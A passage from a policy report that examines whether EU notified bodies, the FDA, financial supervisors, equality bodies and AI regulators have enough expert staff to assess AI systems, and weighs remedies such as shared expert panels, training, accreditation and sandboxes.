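In its 2025 position paper, Team-NB wrote that notified bodies and manufacturers already had "substantial expertise and experience" and that the difficulties would be mainly administrative and legal. It also predicted in the paper that there would be a shortage of designated bodies if countries were slow to pass the necessary laws. By October 2025, Team-NB was warning that a lack of notified bodies could "massively hinder" the AI Act, according to Taylor (2025) in *Euro Roundup*.

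Both statements can be true, because one is about knowledge and the other about official permission. They also suit Team-NB's members, who are paid to assess devices. If the bodies are skilled but have too few designations, the natural response is to designate them quickly with few new checks. Team-NB has asked for more or less that, along with compensation for rising costs. It has also questioned whether the requirements for staff qualifications need to be very detailed, since that would mean hiring more specialists.

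Team-NB's evidence that notified bodies have the expertise is that they have assessed AI devices for years. That is relevant experience, and more than most AI evaluators have with medical devices. But Team-NB doesn't say how often assessors missed a serious fault. A body that has approved 50 programs for reading scans may also have little experience with chatbots that advise patients, which can fail in many more ways.

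Two industry advisers have also doubted notified bodies' skills. Rory Carrillo, a consultant to device companies, says in MD+DI's *The EU AI Act* (2024) that the bodies "are not experts in AI systems" and would probably have to find people who are. Christian Espinosa, who runs a cybersecurity firm for device manufacturers, told Medical Device Network in 2026 that it might be "overly presumptuous" to expect the bodies to be ready. Both men sell advice to companies that find the rules difficult, and neither offers a measurement of the bodies' skills.

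The notified bodies' own recruiters are more credible, because admitting to a shortage doesn't obviously help them sell assessments. At a 2025 conference, reported in RAPS's *Euro Convergence* (2025), BSI's Sarah Mathew said that "everyone is struggling" to hire data scientists and machine-learning experts, who are expensive and in demand elsewhere. BSI had been building up its AI staff since March 2021. TÜV SÜD, another large notified body, was hiring software and AI specialists and teaching them about medical devices.

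BSI has also formed a partnership with Citadel AI, a Japanese firm that tests AI systems, so that complex AI devices would get a rigorous assessment where necessary. In Medtech Insight's *Are Notified Bodies AI-Ready?*, BSI's Mark Thirlwell describes AI as a "fast-developing and highly complex field". The partnership fits badly with Team-NB's view that the remaining difficulties are mostly paperwork. It doesn't prove that BSI's reviewers were inadequate, since a good body may still want specialist tools.

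Stephen Gilbert, a professor of medical device regulation at Dresden University of Technology who doesn't work for a notified body, comes closer to Team-NB's position. He told Medical Device Network that the delay had come more from designating the bodies than from any lack of readiness on their part. He also thinks a responsible manufacturer of AI devices was already doing most of what the AI Act requires. If so, a competent reviewer has less to learn than the length of the Act suggests.

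A separate problem is whether notified bodies want to assess AI products. At the same conference, Koen Cobbaert, a manager at the device company Philips, said that according to Team-NB only 20 of its 44 members were interested in an AI Act designation. The figure is second-hand and from 2025, and Philips would benefit from being able to keep its current notified body. A body might also decline for good commercial reasons, such as having few clients with AI products. If the 20 include the largest bodies, they may handle most of the work anyway, though smaller manufacturers could still have to change assessors.

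This is decent evidence that designation is delayed and hiring is difficult, but there is very little evidence about how well the existing reviewers assess AI. Nobody in this dispute cites a test in which several bodies reviewed the same flawed device, although an authority could run one for much less than it costs to designate a body.

Reviewers' knowledge matters more when standards are missing. A company that follows a harmonised technical standard is presumed to meet the corresponding part of the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, says that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one harmonised standard for AI, on quality management. Until there is one on data, for example, each reviewer has to decide whether a set of photographs is good enough.

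A shortage of assessors has different effects in regulated fields than it does for frontier models. The EU's code of practice lets a frontier model's developer go ahead if it can't find a qualified outside evaluator, so the public may get an unchecked model. A manufacturer whose medical device needs assessment by a notified body can't sell it without a certificate, so patients may wait for a useful device.

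### Reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does most of this assessment itself and doesn't need another authority to designate it, so any shortage of expertise there is mainly among its own staff. By mid-2025, its public list of authorised AI-enabled devices had more than 1,200 entries.

In March 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services announced that the FDA would lose about 3,500 full-time employees, though the department said the cuts would not affect device reviewers. A month earlier, according to the Associated Press, the FDA had dismissed some of its medical-device staff and within days asked them to come back.

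These events don't show how many people at the FDA can assess AI. An agency could lose many support staff with little effect on AI reviews, or keep every device reviewer but lose the few statisticians they consult on difficult AI products. It would be more useful to know how many reviewers have led the assessment of an AI device, and how many of them are still there a year later. Specialists with offers from technology companies are probably the quickest to leave when their jobs look insecure.

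### Financial supervisors

Banks used statistical models to decide on loans long before recent AI, and bank supervisors have long examined such models. These supervisors therefore start with more relevant knowledge than an assessor of surgical instruments. But supervision varies by type of lender.

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence: Use and Oversight in Financial Services* in May 2025. It found that the National Credit Union Administration, which supervises member-owned lenders called credit unions, lacked two important tools. The agency's guidance on managing the risks of models, including AI models, was too limited in scope and detail. It also had no legal power to examine credit unions' technology suppliers, even though credit unions increasingly relied on them for AI.

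Better guidance would help an examiner who doesn't know what to ask about a lending model, but the supervisor also lacks the right to inspect the model's supplier. A small credit union that buys its model from a supplier may not know how it works, and the supervisor can't question the people who do. Hiring machine-learning experts would not give the supervisor that right, so this problem is closer to the one notified bodies have with designation.

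Sector knowledge matters as much in finance as in medicine. An AI evaluator might find that a model accurately predicts missed payments for past borrowers. A lending specialist would ask about the applicants the bank turned down, because nobody knows whether they would have repaid. If the bank rejected most applicants from one district for years, the data contain few repayment records from there, so accuracy on past borrowers is weak evidence of how the model will treat new applicants from that district.

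### Employment and equality bodies

The New York State Comptroller's audit of how New York City enforces its hiring law may be the best measurement of assessors' skill in any of these fields. The Comptroller's team and city officials reviewed the same companies, and the team found 17 possible violations while the city found one. The comparison resembles the exercise with planted faults, except that nobody knows the right answer.

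In Europe, equality bodies help people who have suffered discrimination. The AI Act gives bodies that protect fundamental rights access to documents about high-risk AI. The 2026 amendments require these bodies to request the documents through the market surveillance authority, which should respond without undue delay.

Access to technical documents is useful only to someone who can interpret them. Suppose an equality body receives the technical file for a hiring program. Its lawyers will know which kinds of discrimination the law forbids, but they may not notice that the developer measured bias by sex and by race but not in combination. A statistician might notice that at once but not know that the employer has a lawful reason for one of the differences. The body needs at least one lawyer and one statistician, or a reliable way to borrow them.

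EU directives adopted in 2024 require countries to give equality bodies enough people, money and technical resources to do their work, but do not specify a number of AI specialists. Countries had until June 2026 to bring these rules into national law.

Another of the 2026 changes lets companies that supply or use AI process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, under strict conditions to detect and correct bias. Auditors of hiring tools in New York often didn't know applicants' race or sex, so better data could make bias testing easier. But testing could also become more demanding, because the company must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be enough. An equality body that wants to challenge such a claim will need someone who understands what synthetic data can and can't show.

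### General AI regulators

The Commission gained powers to demand access to the most capable models on 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time. The chairs of the EU code's safety chapter had recommended 100 people for the AI safety unit. If the two are the same unit, it had about a third of the recommended staff.

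If thirty-six people were split evenly across the code's four specified risks, each risk would have nine, or fewer after excluding managers and lawyers. The Commission's outside contractors add capacity, but its staff still have to judge their work. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

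The 2026 amendments also made the AI Office solely responsible for supervising many AI systems whose developer also makes the underlying general-purpose model. The Commission is responsible for any outside assessment that the law requires before such a system is sold. The amending law says the Commission should provide enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but only within the normal budget process. BSI has suggested that notified bodies do these assessments while the AI Office concentrates on enforcement. That might reduce the office's workload, and it would also bring BSI more business.

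National governments have a similar problem, because they must decide whether notified bodies are competent. The AI Act requires the authorities that do this to have enough qualified staff, with knowledge of information technology, AI and law, including fundamental rights. An authority without such staff might reject good applicants or, more likely, approve anyone whose paperwork is in order. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that a week before the August 2025 deadline for choosing these authorities, not every country had formally done so.

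The 27 EU countries can't all expect to hire a first-rate team to judge whether these bodies are qualified. The amended law lets a body already designated under several product laws apply just once under the AI Act, which should reduce the number of decisions. It also introduces codes for different AI technologies, which the older list of medical-device codes lacked. The codes will make it easier to see what each body may assess, provided that the authority assigning them can tell whether the body is qualified for them.

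### The UK's plan for AI assurance

The UK government has responded to the shortage by trying to build up the firms that check AI. An official estimate from 2024 found 524 firms in the UK selling AI assurance, a broad term for services that check whether an AI system works as claimed, but only 84 of them specialised in it. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, which DSIT published in September 2025, lists skills among the obstacles to a good market, along with service quality, access to information and innovation.

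The roadmap describes skills as a difficulty because AI assurance requires an unusual combination of them, including machine learning, law, ethics and knowledge of standards. DSIT therefore planned to bring organisations together to write a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of the skills that assurers need, which could later support professional certification. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

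It makes sense to define the skills before certifying anyone, because a certificate without agreed content would mostly reward firms for their skill at applying. A common framework will help less with sector knowledge, because someone could meet every general requirement for an AI assurer without knowing that family doctors see far fewer skin cancers than specialists do. The framework would have to add specialisms by sector, or certified assurers would have to work with sector specialists.

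*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the training and accreditation of AI auditors as at an early stage. The researchers wrote interview questions, a marking scheme and a report template, and tried them on a document-tagging tool at a large company and a tool that a public agency used to allocate housing help. The materials helped them find problems particular to each system, and six experts gave mostly encouraging comments. But the researchers ran both trials themselves. Giving the materials to a housing official who has never assessed an AI system would better test whether such materials can make up for missing expertise.

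### What could ease the shortages

Sharing experts is the cheapest way to get knowledge that each assessor needs only occasionally. Team-NB's *MD/IVD targeted revision of EU rules* (April 2026) proposed standing expert panels for some difficult categories of device, such as those for rare diseases. It also proposed letting notified bodies use outside specialists for rare or highly specialised products. A body that assesses one AI heart monitor every two years has little reason to employ a specialist in them, but 20 such bodies could easily share one.

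Team-NB also suggested letting notified bodies' staff contribute to the panels, under strict rules on impartiality. This would work like a part-time secondment, with staff bringing what they learned back to their employer. The risk is that a reviewer advises on a product that their own employer is assessing, or on one from a competitor's client. But there are so few specialists that excluding them over every possible conflict could leave the panels short of the people they most need.

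TÜV SÜD hires AI specialists and teaches them about medical devices. A body could instead teach AI to its device reviewers, who already know how to run an assessment. The better choice depends on what the body lacks. A few weeks' training might be enough for a device reviewer to ask whether any patient appears in both sets of photographs, but learning to design a new test for an unfamiliar kind of AI takes much longer. BSI and TÜV SÜD have described their recruitment and training, but not how much better their reviewers became at finding faults.

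More accreditation is a weaker remedy on its own. MD+DI quotes a 2023 paper in which Team-NB argued that extra accreditation "would not bring more expertise" and would take up the bodies' limited capacity. Team-NB's members would have to go through the process, so they are likely to dislike it. But Team-NB is right that accreditation would not add expertise, because an inspection only identifies who is already competent. As a middle course, BSI wants authorities to accept what notified bodies have already shown about their independence and procedures, and to examine only their AI skills. BSI has invested heavily in AI staff and would probably do well in such a check.

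A sandbox lets regulators learn about a product while its developer is still testing it. The UK's medicines and devices regulator runs one for medical AI, called the AI Airlock. Taylor reports that after reviewing a pilot, the regulator chose seven technologies for a second phase lasting until March 2026. Developers could test their products in simulations, with controlled data or in the setting where people would use them. For the mole program, such testing might show how family doctors respond to a run of false alarms, which is hard to learn from a technical file.

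Seven products is a small number, and a sandbox takes up the time of the same specialists who assess ordinary applications. That time is well spent if the regulator writes down what it learned and other assessors use it. A regulator could check whether a sandbox phase makes its staff better at finding faults by giving them a sample application with planted faults before and after the phase.

Some notified bodies may specialise instead. Espinosa mentions one that has decided to assess only software and AI. It could gain experience faster than a body that handles everything from bandages to pacemakers, but it would need outside help with a surgical robot, because the robot's arm can injure a patient even when the AI works correctly.

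Higher pay can help a single employer, as it seems to have helped AISI. If every regulator and notified body raised pay at once, much of the money would just move the same people between employers, at least until more had trained. Mathew expected BSI's costs to rise for this reason, and manufacturers will presumably cover some of the increase through higher fees. This would hurt small manufacturers most, because an assessment costs them a larger share of what a device earns.
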